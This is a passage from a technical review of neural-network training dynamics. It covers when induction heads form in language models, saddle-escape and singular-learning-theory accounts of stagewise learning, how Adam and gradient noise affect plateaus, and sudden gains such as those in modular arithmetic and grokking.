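In the labelling tasks, a network has little to learn besides the induction circuit. A language model also learns spelling, grammar and common phrases from the same text, so its loss is already falling steadily when induction heads form. The loss then falls faster for a short time, rather than going from flat to steep.

### When the heads form

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Most were small models with one to six layers, only some of which had feedforward layers. Six were full-scale models with 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

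Every head gets a prefix-matching score. The model reads a sequence of tokens twice in a row, and the tokens are random so that it can't rely on memorised phrases. At each token of the repeat, an induction head should attend to the token that came next the first time, and the score is the average share of the head's attention that goes to that token. A head counts as an induction head only if it also copies, meaning its output raises the probability of the token it attends to.

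The in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. It measures how much the model gains from the extra context. In models with more than one layer, the gain was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training and about 0.4 nats after 5 billion. A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and a gain of 0.4 nats means the correct token gets about 1.5 times the probability. The gain stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, in the smallest models as well as the largest.

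Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump there. Everywhere else the loss fell more and more slowly, but at the bump its fall sped up. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and gained little from the extra context.

The changes in individual predictions also fit an induction circuit. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing later occurrences of the name "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

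It is less clear how abrupt the transition is in large models. Olsson and colleagues saved the small models every 50 steps, but saved the full-scale ones only when the number of steps doubled. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is one doubling, so a gradual change could look like a sudden one. In the small models, the transition also overlaps with the end of the learning-rate warm-up, the early period in which the optimiser's steps grow. This makes the transition's timing harder to compare with a predicted escape time.

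### Causal evidence and correlations

The heads and the ability appear together at every model size, but this is only a correlation, and Olsson and colleagues point out that something else could cause both. For example, the models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other circuits. Other heads do specialise early in training. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) defines the transition by the rapid appearance of both induction heads and heads that follow syntax.

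To test for a causal link, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head no longer needs help from an earlier layer. In their "smeared key" models, the key at position j becomes

σkⱼ + (1 − σ)kⱼ₋₁,

where each head learns its own σ between 0 and 1. The key can now carry a record of the previous token without a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

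They also removed individual heads from trained small models and remeasured the in-context learning score. In models without feedforward layers, almost all of the gain from context came from induction heads. In models with feedforward layers, removing induction heads also reduced the gain, but their share is harder to determine because attention and feedforward layers interact.

| Evidence | Small models without feedforward layers | Small models with feedforward layers | Full-scale models |
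|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and ability appear together | Correlation | Correlation | Correlation |
| Smeared keys move the transition | Causal | Causal | Not tested |
| Removing heads reduces the ability | Causal, for most of the ability | Causal, for at least part of it | Not tested |

The remaining evidence for large models consists of examples and analogy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that copy random sequences also match more abstract patterns. In a made-up classification task, one of them put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines from the correct category. This shows that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but it doesn't establish how much of the model's in-context learning they provide.

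Even the causal results are mostly about what the heads do. Removing a head from a trained model shows that the model uses the head, but not why the head took 2.5 billion tokens to form. Only the smeared-key experiment provides evidence about the delay.

### Replications on open models

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2 models with 50 to 350 million parameters, using many batch sizes and context lengths. They added checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models, with up to 7 billion parameters. The number of updates before induction heads started to form was close to

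e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no significant difference. Converted into tokens, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values.

For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by about 55%.

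Gradient flow has no batch size, so theories based on it can't explain this part of the formula. The effect of batch size must come from gradient noise or the optimiser's settings. Context length also has the opposite effect to the one the toy models predict. In those models, a longer context delays the circuit because untrained attention gives the right token a smaller share. In text, a longer context provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs of tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these advantages outweigh the harder search.

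In one set of runs on artificial text, 10% of tokens had already appeared earlier in the sequence. Induction heads formed when these repeated tokens were followed by the same token as before at least 30% of the time, but not when this happened only 10% or 20% of the time. In ordinary text, more repetition made the heads stronger without significantly changing when they appeared. A model can therefore lack induction heads because its data has too little repetition of this kind, however long it trains.

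In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) studied ten checkpoints from each of three open models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. At least three strong induction heads were present by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. These figures are upper limits on when the heads formed, because the checkpoints are far apart and OLMoE's first one comes after 20 billion tokens of training.

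Xu also measured how many directions each head's output spans. In the head that was Pythia's strongest induction head at the end of training, this number rose from about 3 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, but the head didn't yet attend to the right token. At 1.1 billion tokens, it gave that token only 4 times as much attention as a typical position, and at 6.3 billion, 172 times as much. This kind of hidden growth happens before a saddle escape, but it would also occur if the circuit developed slowly under a weak gradient.

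After the circuit formed, other heads often replaced the ones that first made it up. In each model, only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final circuit were in both. OLMoE's two strongest early heads gave the right token more than 150 times as much attention as a typical position, but at most 3 times as much by the end of training. The simplest saddle-to-saddle theories don't explain this turnover, because in them each escape adds a unit whose function stays the same.

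### Five stages in a small model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, studied what a model learns before the induction circuit. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters and no feedforward layers on text from the Pile, a large public dataset. They divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity, and looked for changes in the model within each stage.

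| Steps | What the model learned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token usually follows the current one | Predictions came close to the bigram frequencies of the training text |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | Loss on these sequences fell relative to other text, and erasing position information began to hurt |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | Two first-layer heads attended more to the preceding token |
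| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | Prefix-matching scores rose in two second-layer heads, and the in-context learning score improved |
| After 17,000 | No clear change found | |

This model stored the bigram frequencies of its training text in its weights, whereas the networks in the Markov chain experiments counted bigrams in the current sequence.

Some preparation for the circuit occurred during the second stage, when the second-layer heads that later became induction heads began to read from the directions that the future previous-token heads wrote to. The attention patterns of the future induction heads and the model's in-context learning had not yet changed.

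Four more runs with different random seeds went through the same first four stages. The boundaries between stages are the points where the curve of the complexity measure levels off. Their exact positions depend on how much that curve is smoothed, and they are not clearly visible in the loss. The stages are good evidence that the model learns these skills in order, but they aren't the kind of plateau that saddle escape is supposed to explain.

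### Complexity and singular learning theory

The complexity measure comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many weight settings compute the same function. The two-weight network is an example, because every pair with uv = s fits the data perfectly.

The local learning coefficient λ describes how the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within δ of a minimum shrinks as δ does. The volume is roughly proportional to δ^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. A low λ means that the weights can vary in many ways with little effect on the loss.

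| Loss near the minimum | λ | Volume when δ is 10,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| w² | ½ | 100 times smaller |
| w⁴ | ¼ | 10 times smaller |
| Doesn't depend on w | 0 | Unchanged |

When the weights contribute separately to the loss, their coefficients add up. A model whose loss is quadratic in each of its d weights has λ = d/2, so the coefficient works like a count of the weights in use. The losses w² and 100w² have the same coefficient, even though their curvatures differ.

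The theory describes Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every weight setting given n samples of data. The region around a minimum with loss L is more probable if its free energy is lower, and for large n this is approximately

nL + λ ln n.

The first term favours accuracy and the second favours simplicity. Because n grows faster than ln n, a simple solution can be more probable at first and then become less probable than a more accurate one as n increases.

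Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a coefficient 20 higher. The two are equally probable when 0.01n = 20 ln n, at about n = 19,800. At 19,000 samples the simple solution is about 1,100 times more probable, and at 20,600 the complex one is about 1,500 times more probable. So 8% more data almost completely reverses the odds, although neither solution has changed. Several such reversals in a row would produce stages.

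Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as an analogy, since ordinary training is not Bayesian inference. They cite earlier work in which both Bayesian inference and gradient descent jumped between solutions in small autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their inputs. The general relationship between Bayesian inference and gradient descent is still unknown.

Measuring λ during training is also a problem, because λ is defined only at a minimum and, as Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge, a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. To estimate λ at a checkpoint, they moved the weights with noisy gradient steps, added a force pulling them back to the checkpoint, and recorded how much the loss rose on average. Near a saddle, the noisy steps could find lower losses and distort the estimate. In practice the estimates were stable when the pull was strong enough, but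 there is no theory yet of what they measure away from a minimum.

### Where the two accounts differ

Saddle escape describes the path the weights take from their starting point. Singular learning theory compares regions of weight space, whether or not a downhill path connects them, so the two accounts make different predictions.

| Change | Saddle escape | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|
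| Smaller starting weights | Longer wait | No direct effect |
| More distinct training samples | No direct effect | Can favour a more complex solution |
| Barrier between two solutions | Gradient flow can't cross it | The preferred solution can still change |
| Complexity falls while the loss stays the same | Not predicted | Can be favoured |

In the linear networks of Martin and colleagues, the time training spends near each saddle depends on ε but not on the number of samples.

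Language models usually see each text only once, so the number of training steps and the number of samples increase together. Training for many steps on a fixed set of texts would separate their effects. In the task with three groups of positions, with only 600 training samples, the version of the network that did best on new data had learned a simpler solution. The trade-off between loss and complexity would predict this, but ordinary overfitting also explains it.

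The two accounts could also both be true of the same training run. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that gradient noise doesn't fundamentally change the sequence of saddles. When the training labels were noisy, each mode eventually followed roughly a Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially as the loss rises. A Bayesian posterior has a similar form. Saddles could therefore determine when a network learns something, while a Bayesian trade-off could determine where its weights settle afterwards.

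Neither account fully explains the third stage of the small language model. The estimated coefficient fell while the previous-token heads were forming, so the model seemed to become simpler as it built part of a new circuit. In both saddle-to-saddle theory for linear networks and the standard examples in singular learning theory, solutions become steadily more complex. A lower coefficient at the same loss would reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider the full explanation an open problem.

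Later work estimated the coefficient for one attention head at a time in a similar two-layer model. According to Barez and colleagues, the coefficient followed similar curves over training in heads with the same function, so it can help sort heads without a test designed for each type. They also note that the evidence for the coefficient is largely retrospective. Researchers have matched its changes to known events once training was over, but nobody has used it to predict a transition in advance.

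### A sharp change from smooth heads

A model can improve suddenly without a sudden change in any of its heads. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many heads gradually became induction heads and their contributions were largely additive.

Suppose the wrong token starts with a score 4 higher than the right one, and eight heads each add to the right token's score an amount that grows gradually from 0 to 1. The softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

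| Development of each head | Probability of the right token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 75% | 0.88 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.0 |

One fully developed head would raise the probability only from 0.02 to 0.05, but all eight together would raise it to 0.98. The model's top choice changes when each head is half developed, so an accuracy score would jump even though every head improved at a constant rate.

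The loss in this example falls quickly from the start, so it doesn't jump. Adding up the effects of heads that each improve smoothly can explain a sudden rise in accuracy, but it can't by itself explain the transition that Olsson and colleagues saw, because the in-context learning score is a difference between losses. For that score to change sharply, the heads have to start improving faster at about the same time. This could happen if several induction heads depended on the same previous-token head.

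### Missing measurements

There appears to be no published measurement of the gradient norm, or of negative curvature, as a language model goes through the induction transition.

The closest results concern other models or other kinds of curvature. Hoogland and colleagues computed Hessian statistics for a second transformer, trained on regression tasks. The trace and the largest eigenvalues revealed only one of the four stage boundaries they had found with the learning coefficient. These statistics mostly reflect the directions where the loss curves upwards most strongly, while a test for a strict saddle needs the most negative eigenvalue.

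Calculating even the largest eigenvalue directly takes too much compute for large language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) proposes a measure that takes less. Because this measure stands in for the largest eigenvalue, it wouldn't reveal the escape direction at a saddle.

The gradient of the whole model can't be zero before the transition, because the loss is still falling. A saddle could still delay the induction circuit if it involves only some of the weights. Suppose the loss is the sum of the two-weight loss and an unrelated term for another skill. While u and v are close to zero, the network can keep improving at the other skill, so the total loss falls and the total gradient is large. To find such a saddle, researchers would have to measure the gradient and curvature for the circuit's weights separately. This should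 be practical in a model with 3 million parameters, because standard methods can find the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue without computing the whole matrix.

Barez and colleagues relate the specialisation of attention heads to symmetry breaking, in which heads that start out interchangeable develop different functions. Heads leave a saddle this way in some of the small models. Barez and colleagues judge that the link to saddle-to-saddle dynamics is not yet fully established in realistic transformers, and the missing measurements support that judgement.

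### The four checks in language models

On the first check, there is some evidence about the function the model computes but none about the gradient. In Olsson and colleagues' small models, the loss curves of the deeper models separated from the one-layer model's curve only at the transition. The extra layers seem to have added little until then, as expected near a solution inherited from a smaller network. But models with similar losses can compute different functions, and nobody has shown that the gradient for the circuit's weights nearly vanishes.

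Nobody has calculated an unstable direction and used it to predict that induction heads come next. In the small language model, previous-token heads developed before induction heads, whereas in the three-weight models of Reddy and of Muşat and colleagues, the previous-token head develops last. The language model's previous-token heads probably came first because attending to the previous token helps with common phrases even without induction heads. This order is closer to the one in the model of Wang and colleagues, where the first layer is ready before the second starts to learn. A saddle is still possible with this order, in the key and query weights of the induction head.

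The third check requires varying the starting scale, which none of these studies did. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts the timing well from batch size and context length, but it has no term for the starting scale, ε. It is equally consistent with a saddle escape whose speed depends on the data and with slow growth under a weak gradient.

The smeared keys are the best intervention so far. They supply part of the circuit, which makes the transition come earlier or appear where it was absent. As with clamping in the labelling task, though, the same effect would occur with or without a saddle. A more decisive experiment would shrink only the initial key and query weights of the later layers in a small language model, and test whether the induction heads form later by the amount the theory predicts.

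## Adam, gradient noise and ordinary initialisation

Most of the proofs so far concern gradient flow from very small weights. Language models start from larger weights, normalise their internal signals, and train on noisy gradients with Adam or a similar optimiser. These differences can shorten or remove a plateau, and some change the order in which a network learns.

### How small are ordinary starting weights?

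GPT-2 started most of its weight matrices with random entries of standard deviation 0.02. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model from December 2024, used 0.006. Near the origin, the relevant measure of a matrix's size is its gain, the factor by which it changes the length of a typical vector. Multiplying a vector by a matrix adds up many entries, so the gain can be much larger than the individual entries. For a square random matrix, it is about the standard deviation times the square root of the width. The gain is 0.55 for the smallest GPT-2 model, which is 768 wide, and 0.51 for DeepSeek-V3, which is 7,168 wide.

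Rawal and DeWeese also define small layers by their gain. Their theorem treats layers with standard schemes such as Xavier or He initialisation, which adjust the variance to the width, as ordinary unless they are multiplied by an extra factor ε. GPT-2 further shrank the matrices through which layers add to each position's vector, dividing them by the square root of the number of such layers. This makes the matrices about five times smaller in a model with 24 such layers. If the theorem carried over to transformers, one small matrix along a path would cause almost no delay.

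Attention scores start small but not close to zero: a typical initial score in the smallest GPT-2 model is about 0.3. A position with a score of 3 gets 20 times the attention of one with a score of 0, so scores have to grow about tenfold before a head becomes selective. They do so when the query and key weights both grow only threefold. In the two-weight network, there is no plateau when the weights start at a third of their final size.

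However, a circuit may depend on information that makes up only a small part of each vector. If that part is a tenth of the length of both vectors, it contributes about 0.003 to the score, and that contribution has to grow a thousandfold. So a model with ordinary starting weights can still start close to a saddle for that circuit.

### What normalisation does to the starting scale

Layer normalisation rescales each position's vector to a standard size, usually before each attention and feedforward layer. Suppose a matrix W affects the loss only through a vector that the network then normalises. Multiplying W by a positive constant c leaves the loss unchanged, apart from the effect of the tiny constant added to prevent division by zero. The gradient at cW is therefore 1/c times the gradient at W. If W starts ten times smaller, its gradient is ten times larger, and under gradient flow its direction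 changes 100 times faster. Near a saddle at the origin, by contrast, smaller weights learn more slowly.

In a typical transformer, the normalised vector is a sum of the token embedding and the outputs of earlier layers. Shrinking all the matrices that contribute to this sum by the same factor has almost no effect on what the network computes, but shrinking the query and key matrices makes attention more uniform. Some recent models, including OLMo 2 and Qwen3, also normalise the queries and keys. In those models, shrinking the query and key weights does not shrink the attention scores, so it would not test for a saddle in an induction head.

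### Sign descent from a small start

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It moves the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. If the gradient is steady and free of noise, this ratio is 1 or −1, however small the gradient. Every weight then moves at the same fixed speed in the direction that lowers the loss, which is called sign descent.

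This example uses the diagonal linear network with modes of strength s = 2 and s = 1, and all weights start at ε. Under sign descent, both weights of a mode equal ε + t at time t, so its learned strength is (ε + t)², or about t². It stops growing when it reaches s, at about time √s. The table gives the time at which each mode is half learned. Times for the two methods are in different units, so the useful comparison is between rows.

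| Starting weights | Gradient flow, s = 2 | Gradient flow, s = 1 | Sign descent, s = 2 | Sign descent, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.000001 | 7.1 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Under sign descent, the wait of order ln(1/ε) disappears and the weaker mode finishes first. The saddles are still there, and weights that start at exactly zero still don't move, but sign descent leaves the origin at full speed and doesn't pass near the saddle where only the stronger mode is learned. At time 1, it has learned all of the weaker mode and half of the stronger one. The loss is then 0.5, the same as at that saddle, but the network computes a different function and the gradient has length 1.4 instead of zero.

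Adding layers doesn't bring the delay back. With L layers and small ε, the strength of a mode grows as t^L, so the delay of order 1/ε^(L−2) disappears too. The curve still starts flatter with more layers, and with four, a mode is only 6% learned halfway through. A loss curve can therefore start flat and then fall steeply even if the starting scale hardly matters.

### When noise brings the wait back

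Suppose the batch-to-batch noise in a weight's gradient has standard deviation σ, much larger than the average gradient g. The square root of Adam's second running average is then about σ, and the average step is proportional to g/σ. The average step therefore depends on the size of the average gradient again, as in gradient flow.

Exponential escape returns if the gradient noise σ stays constant near the saddle, where the weights are small. Then du/dt = sv/σ and dv/dt = su/σ, so both weights grow exponentially and the wait is about σ ln(1/ε)/s. But in the two-weight network, the gradient for u on each batch is v times an error measured on that batch, so the signal and the noise both shrink with v. Adam divides the signal by the noise, so the weights move at a steady speed proportional to s, even though the noise is much larger than the signal.

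| Noise in the gradient | Growth of small weights | Effect of dividing ε by ten | Mode that finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Steady, at the same speed for every mode | Almost none | Weaker |
| Large, but shrinks with the weights | Steady, faster for stronger modes | Almost none | Stronger |
| Large and constant | Exponential | Adds a fixed amount to the wait | Stronger |

These results describe average motion and ignore random wandering. A transformer probably has some noise of the constant kind, because each weight takes part in many computations, and the rest of the model can keep adding noise to a circuit's weights while the circuit's own signal is weak. Adam's running averages also retain noise from earlier steps. This noise could explain why the n-gram transformers still plateaued under Adam, though nobody has measured the signal-to-noise ratio on those plateaus.

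Plain stochastic gradient descent, without Adam's rescaling, still has the exponential wait. Corlouer and colleagues trained a six-layer linear network to learn five singular values. It learned them in descending order with or without gradient noise, but took longer with noise. The two-weight network suggests one reason. Near the origin, each step multiplies u + v by a factor that varies from batch to batch, and varying factors give slower typical growth than a constant factor with the same average. If the factor is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.7, its average is 1.1, but the typical growth factor per step is only about 1.025.

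Corlouer and colleagues also derived the strength of the noise along each mode, assuming that the layers stay aligned and balanced. The noise peaks before the network has fully learned the mode, then falls to zero if the training labels are exact. Experiments without those assumptions showed qualitatively the same pattern.

### Published results on Adam-like optimisers

The sign-descent calculation agrees with a theorem that Dragutinović and colleagues present for simplified Muon and credit largely to earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues. In both, each mode starts at almost zero and its strength is the smaller of t² and s. Sign descent and simplified Muon are identical in the diagonal model, because setting every singular value of a diagonal gradient to one leaves only the signs of its entries. They differ in a network with full matrices, because Adam rescales individual weights and Muon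 rescales whole directions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Adam avoids saddles in general.

For linear attention on the regression task, Dragutinović and colleagues proved that simplified Muon learns a direction with variance λ in time proportional to λ^(−1/3) when prompts are long. For variances of 2 and 1, the times are about 0.8 and 1 in Muon's time units, regardless of the starting scale. Under gradient flow, they were about 25 and 100 when the weights started at 0.01. The proof assumes that the heads start aligned with separate input directions.

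Avoiding saddles can change the final solution as well as the speed. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer softmax transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested it on steps of −2, which it had never seen. With stochastic gradient descent, the model did almost as well on −2 as on 2, but with the full version of Muon it did poorly. The model trained with gradient descent relied mostly on one head, while the Muon model used its heads more equally. This fits the idea that learning one head at a time encourages a shared solution, but the experiment didn't establish that a saddle caused the difference.

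*Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) studies sign descent as a stand-in for Adam. Suppose one weight in a pair starts at zero and the other at a small value λ. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to their product, gradient flow initially changes the product at a rate of λ²|g|, while sign descent changes it at a rate of λ. At λ = 0.01, these rates are 0.0001|g| and 0.01. In the paper's simulation of a three-layer diagonal network that started near a saddle, sign descent reached the minimum much sooner than gradient descent with small steps.

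Jacobs and colleagues also looked for this effect when fine-tuning a pretrained image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. With a small learning rate, stochastic gradient descent reached 19% accuracy and Adam reached 95%. The Hessian had fewer and weaker negative eigenvalues after training with Adam, which they interpret as better escape from saddles. But negative curvature also occurs far from any fixed point, and a model that has barely moved would have low accuracy whether or not a saddle was nearby. With a larger learning rate, stochastic gradient descent reached 94%.

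Noise can also help Adam escape faster. Innocenti and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive optimisers rescaled the noise near fixed points to be about equally strong in every direction, including the direction of escape.

Rescaling small gradients can cause problems at the start of training. Adam's first step is exact sign descent, because its averages contain only one gradient. *Revisiting the Initial Steps in Adaptive Gradient Descent Optimization* (2024) tested this on a simple function of one variable. Standard Adam ended in a poor minimum, while stochastic gradient descent and Adam with warm-up both ended near the best one.

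A test of an escape formula also has to allow for warm-up, because time in gradient flow corresponds to the sum of the learning rates, not to the number of steps. DeepSeek-V3 raised its learning rate steadily over the first 2,000 steps, so those steps count as only about 1,000 steps at the full learning rate.

### General theorems about escape

The general theory of saddle escape doesn't depend on the type of network. Rawal and DeWeese summarise its main results and explain why those results don't settle how long these plateaus last.

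Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that gradient descent from a random start almost surely does not converge to a strict saddle. In the two-weight network with positive s, for example, a random start has zero probability of landing on the line u = −v, which leads to the origin. But the theorem doesn't cover how long training stays near a saddle before leaving it.

In 2017, Du and colleagues showed that gradient descent without added noise can take exponential time to pass through a sequence of saddles. This can happen if the weights move closer, during each wait at a saddle, to the set of points that lead into the next one. If every wait is twice as long as the one before, for example, the twentieth is about 500,000 times as long as the first. The modes of a linear network don't cause this kind of delay, because the later ones keep growing while the network learns the earlier ones.

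Noise can prevent such delays. Ge and colleagues (2015) and Jin and colleagues (2017) showed that noisy or deliberately perturbed gradient descent escapes a saddle efficiently if the saddle has enough negative curvature and the noise pushes the weights in suitable directions. If noise moves the two-weight network a distance r from the origin along the escape direction, the weights reach ordinary size in a time of about ln(1/r)/s.

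The noise in real training may not push in those directions. For instance, it can't separate two identical neurons. Corlouer and colleagues cite a related result that, in deep linear networks, the noise of stochastic gradient descent can't make the weight matrices jump from a lower rank to a higher one, although noise of equal strength in every direction can.

Degenerate saddles fall outside these guarantees because they have no negative curvature to drive exponential growth. With three layers of small weights, escape after a push of size r takes time of order 1/r instead of ln(1/r). A random start can also converge to the saddle. For example, with the one-weight loss x³, gradient flow from any positive x approaches zero and never passes it, although the loss is lower for negative x.

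### Learning in sequence without a saddle

A different optimiser can produce a plateau, a drop and an orderly sequence of features without a saddle escape. One such optimiser, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It calculates the gradient there, then uses that gradient to update the original weights. This is meant to find solutions where small changes to the weights don't raise the loss much.

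Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, analysed SAM on a two-layer diagonal linear network that classifies a single example. Each feature j has a strength μⱼ in the data. If both layers start with the same positive weights, the network's coefficient for that feature grows at a relative rate of

2μⱼ(1 − ρμⱼ/n),

in a rescaled time that doesn't affect comparisons between features. Here n is √2 times the length of the vector whose entries are each feature's strength times its current weight. The rate is highest for the feature whose strength is closest to n/(2ρ). As the weights grow, n increases and the fastest growth moves from weak features to strong ones.

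| n/ρ | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −4.8 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

At first the strongest feature shrinks, because SAM's uphill move changes its gradient the most. In an experiment with six features, the loss plateaued early while SAM mainly strengthened the weaker features, then fell quickly once SAM began mainly strengthening the stronger ones. Ordinary gradient descent lowered the loss more steadily on the same problem, without the plateau.

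Moon and colleagues state that saddle escape doesn't drive this sequence. Every feature is active from the start, but the one that grows fastest changes during training. Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait near a strict saddle, whereas with SAM, weights that start below a threshold shrink to zero and the network never learns the task. A range of starting scales above the threshold produces the sequence, and still larger weights favour the strongest feature throughout. Varying the starting scale would therefore distinguish this mechanism from a saddle escape, even though the loss curve and the order of learning could both suggest one.

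## Sudden gains in algorithmic tasks, syntax and benchmark scores

Researchers have also described sudden gains in arithmetic, grammar and benchmark scores, usually without identifying a fixed point or predicting an escape time. A saddle explanation would have to do both, and account for the gains better than explanations based on the data, the model's capacity or the scoring method.

### Nearly parallel vectors on an arithmetic plateau

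Gopalani and Hu trained a transformer to add neighbouring numbers modulo 17. During the plateau, it copies the first number correctly and then mostly repeats one token for the rest of the output. It does this because the network's final vectors at different positions are nearly parallel. Leaving out the first output position, their average cosine similarity reached about 0.95, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Nearly parallel vectors lead to nearly the same prediction at every position. Since the network outputs its most probable token, it repeats that token even if it is barely more likely than the rest.

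The vectors enter the attention layer pointing in different directions and leave it nearly parallel and much longer, so attention must be adding almost the same large vector at every position. This rules out the simplest candidate for a saddle, the point where attention contributes nothing. At any fixed point near this plateau, attention must already have a large but incorrect effect on the vectors.

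The network doesn't learn the repetition from its training data. When it had to compute running totals, with inputs chosen so that neighbouring totals always differed, it still output only a few distinct tokens during the plateau. The loss had no plateau when the task was to repeat the first number 16 times. Other tasks had their own partial solutions. When adding four-digit numbers, for example, the network first learned the leading digit of the answer, which is the final carry.

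Attention may take so long to learn because attending to only one of the two correct positions barely lowers the loss. The inputs run from 1 to 16, so the sum of two of them modulo 17 is almost equally likely to be any of 17 values, and ignoring the inputs gives a loss of about 2.83 on each sum. A network that attends to one of the numbers can rule out a single answer, which lowers the loss to 2.77. Attending to both can lower it to zero, so one correct position alone brings only about 2% of the possible gain. The two positions depend on each other much as u and v do, but attending to one still helps slightly, so the delay could come from a weak gradient without a saddle.

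Gopalani and Hu found the plateau with both stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and it lasted longer with softmax attention than with linear attention. They didn't measure the gradient or vary the starting scale, and the proofs for diagonal attention don't cover their network.

The same symptoms, similar vectors and repeated tokens, also appeared early in the training of some language models. Four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters answered 100 science questions at several points in training. The average cosine similarity between the vectors for different output tokens was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers consisted of one repeated token, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

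A model that has learned only how common each token is makes the same prediction everywhere, so we would expect its vectors to be parallel. The one-head model in *Focus and Dilution* makes this kind of prediction at a saddle. The first few hundred training steps of a language model would therefore be a good time to measure the gradient, but the similarity scores alone don't show that training slows down then.

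### Three stages in a puzzle about stones and potions

*Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) identifies what a transformer learns at each rise in its accuracy. The task is a puzzle with eight stones at the corners of a cube. Each potion moves a stone along one edge, and a second potion moves it back. The stones and potion effects change from one puzzle to the next, but the cube stays the same. The prompt shows the effects of two pairs of potions, and the transformer has to predict the effects of the third. Leaving out that pair splits the cube into two halves of four stones, and the answer is always in the half that doesn't contain the starting stone.

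Overall accuracy is the product of three rates: how often the model names a stone from this puzzle, how often such a stone is in the correct half, and how often a stone from the correct half is the right one. A four-layer transformer with about 2 million parameters learned these three skills at different times.

| Epochs | What improved |
|---|---|
| 20–100 | Naming one of the 8 stones in the puzzle, out of 108 possible stones |
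| 100–240 | Finding the right stone within the correct half |
| 220–320 | Choosing the correct half |

The model could find the right stone within a half before it knew which half to use because each stone also carries a reward value, and the values of neighbouring stones follow a fixed pattern. The model learned to use this pattern to find the three neighbours of the starting stone. Two of them are in the wrong half and one is the answer, so a random choice among the three lands in the correct half only a third of the time. The share of answers in the correct half did fall below 50% during the second stage. When Saha and colleagues hid all the reward values from the trained model, its accuracy fell below 10%.

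This is a good start on the first check of a saddle account because it identifies specific functions to look for, such as choosing evenly among the eight stones or among the three neighbours. The next step would be to find weights that compute one of these functions and test whether the gradient vanishes there. Learning that went only from coarse to fine would have put the choice of half in second place, so a saddle theory can also be tested on whether it predicts the observed order.

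A jump in the loss curve can have other causes. *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics* (2026) found two stages of learning in transformers trained on another modular addition task. It also found loss spikes, which it attributes to high curvature in the normalisation layers. A drop just after such a spike may only be a recovery from a step that was too large.

### Why grokking needs a different account

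An ordinary plateau ends because the weights can still move in a direction that lowers the training loss. In grokking, that loss is already near zero during the long wait before accuracy on new examples jumps, so there is almost nothing left to lower and something else has to move the weights. Grokking also requires a fixed set of examples that the network sees repeatedly. Gopalani and Hu drew 256 new sequences at every step and used no weight decay, so their plateau can't be grokking.

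A small example shows how weight decay can end the wait. Suppose there are ten training examples, and the correct answer to each is 1. The network's output for example i is mᵢ + uv. The weight mᵢ helps only with that example, while uv applies to every example, including new ones. With weight decay of strength λ, gradient flow minimises

½ Σ(1 − mᵢ − uv)² + ½λ(Σmᵢ² + u² + v²).

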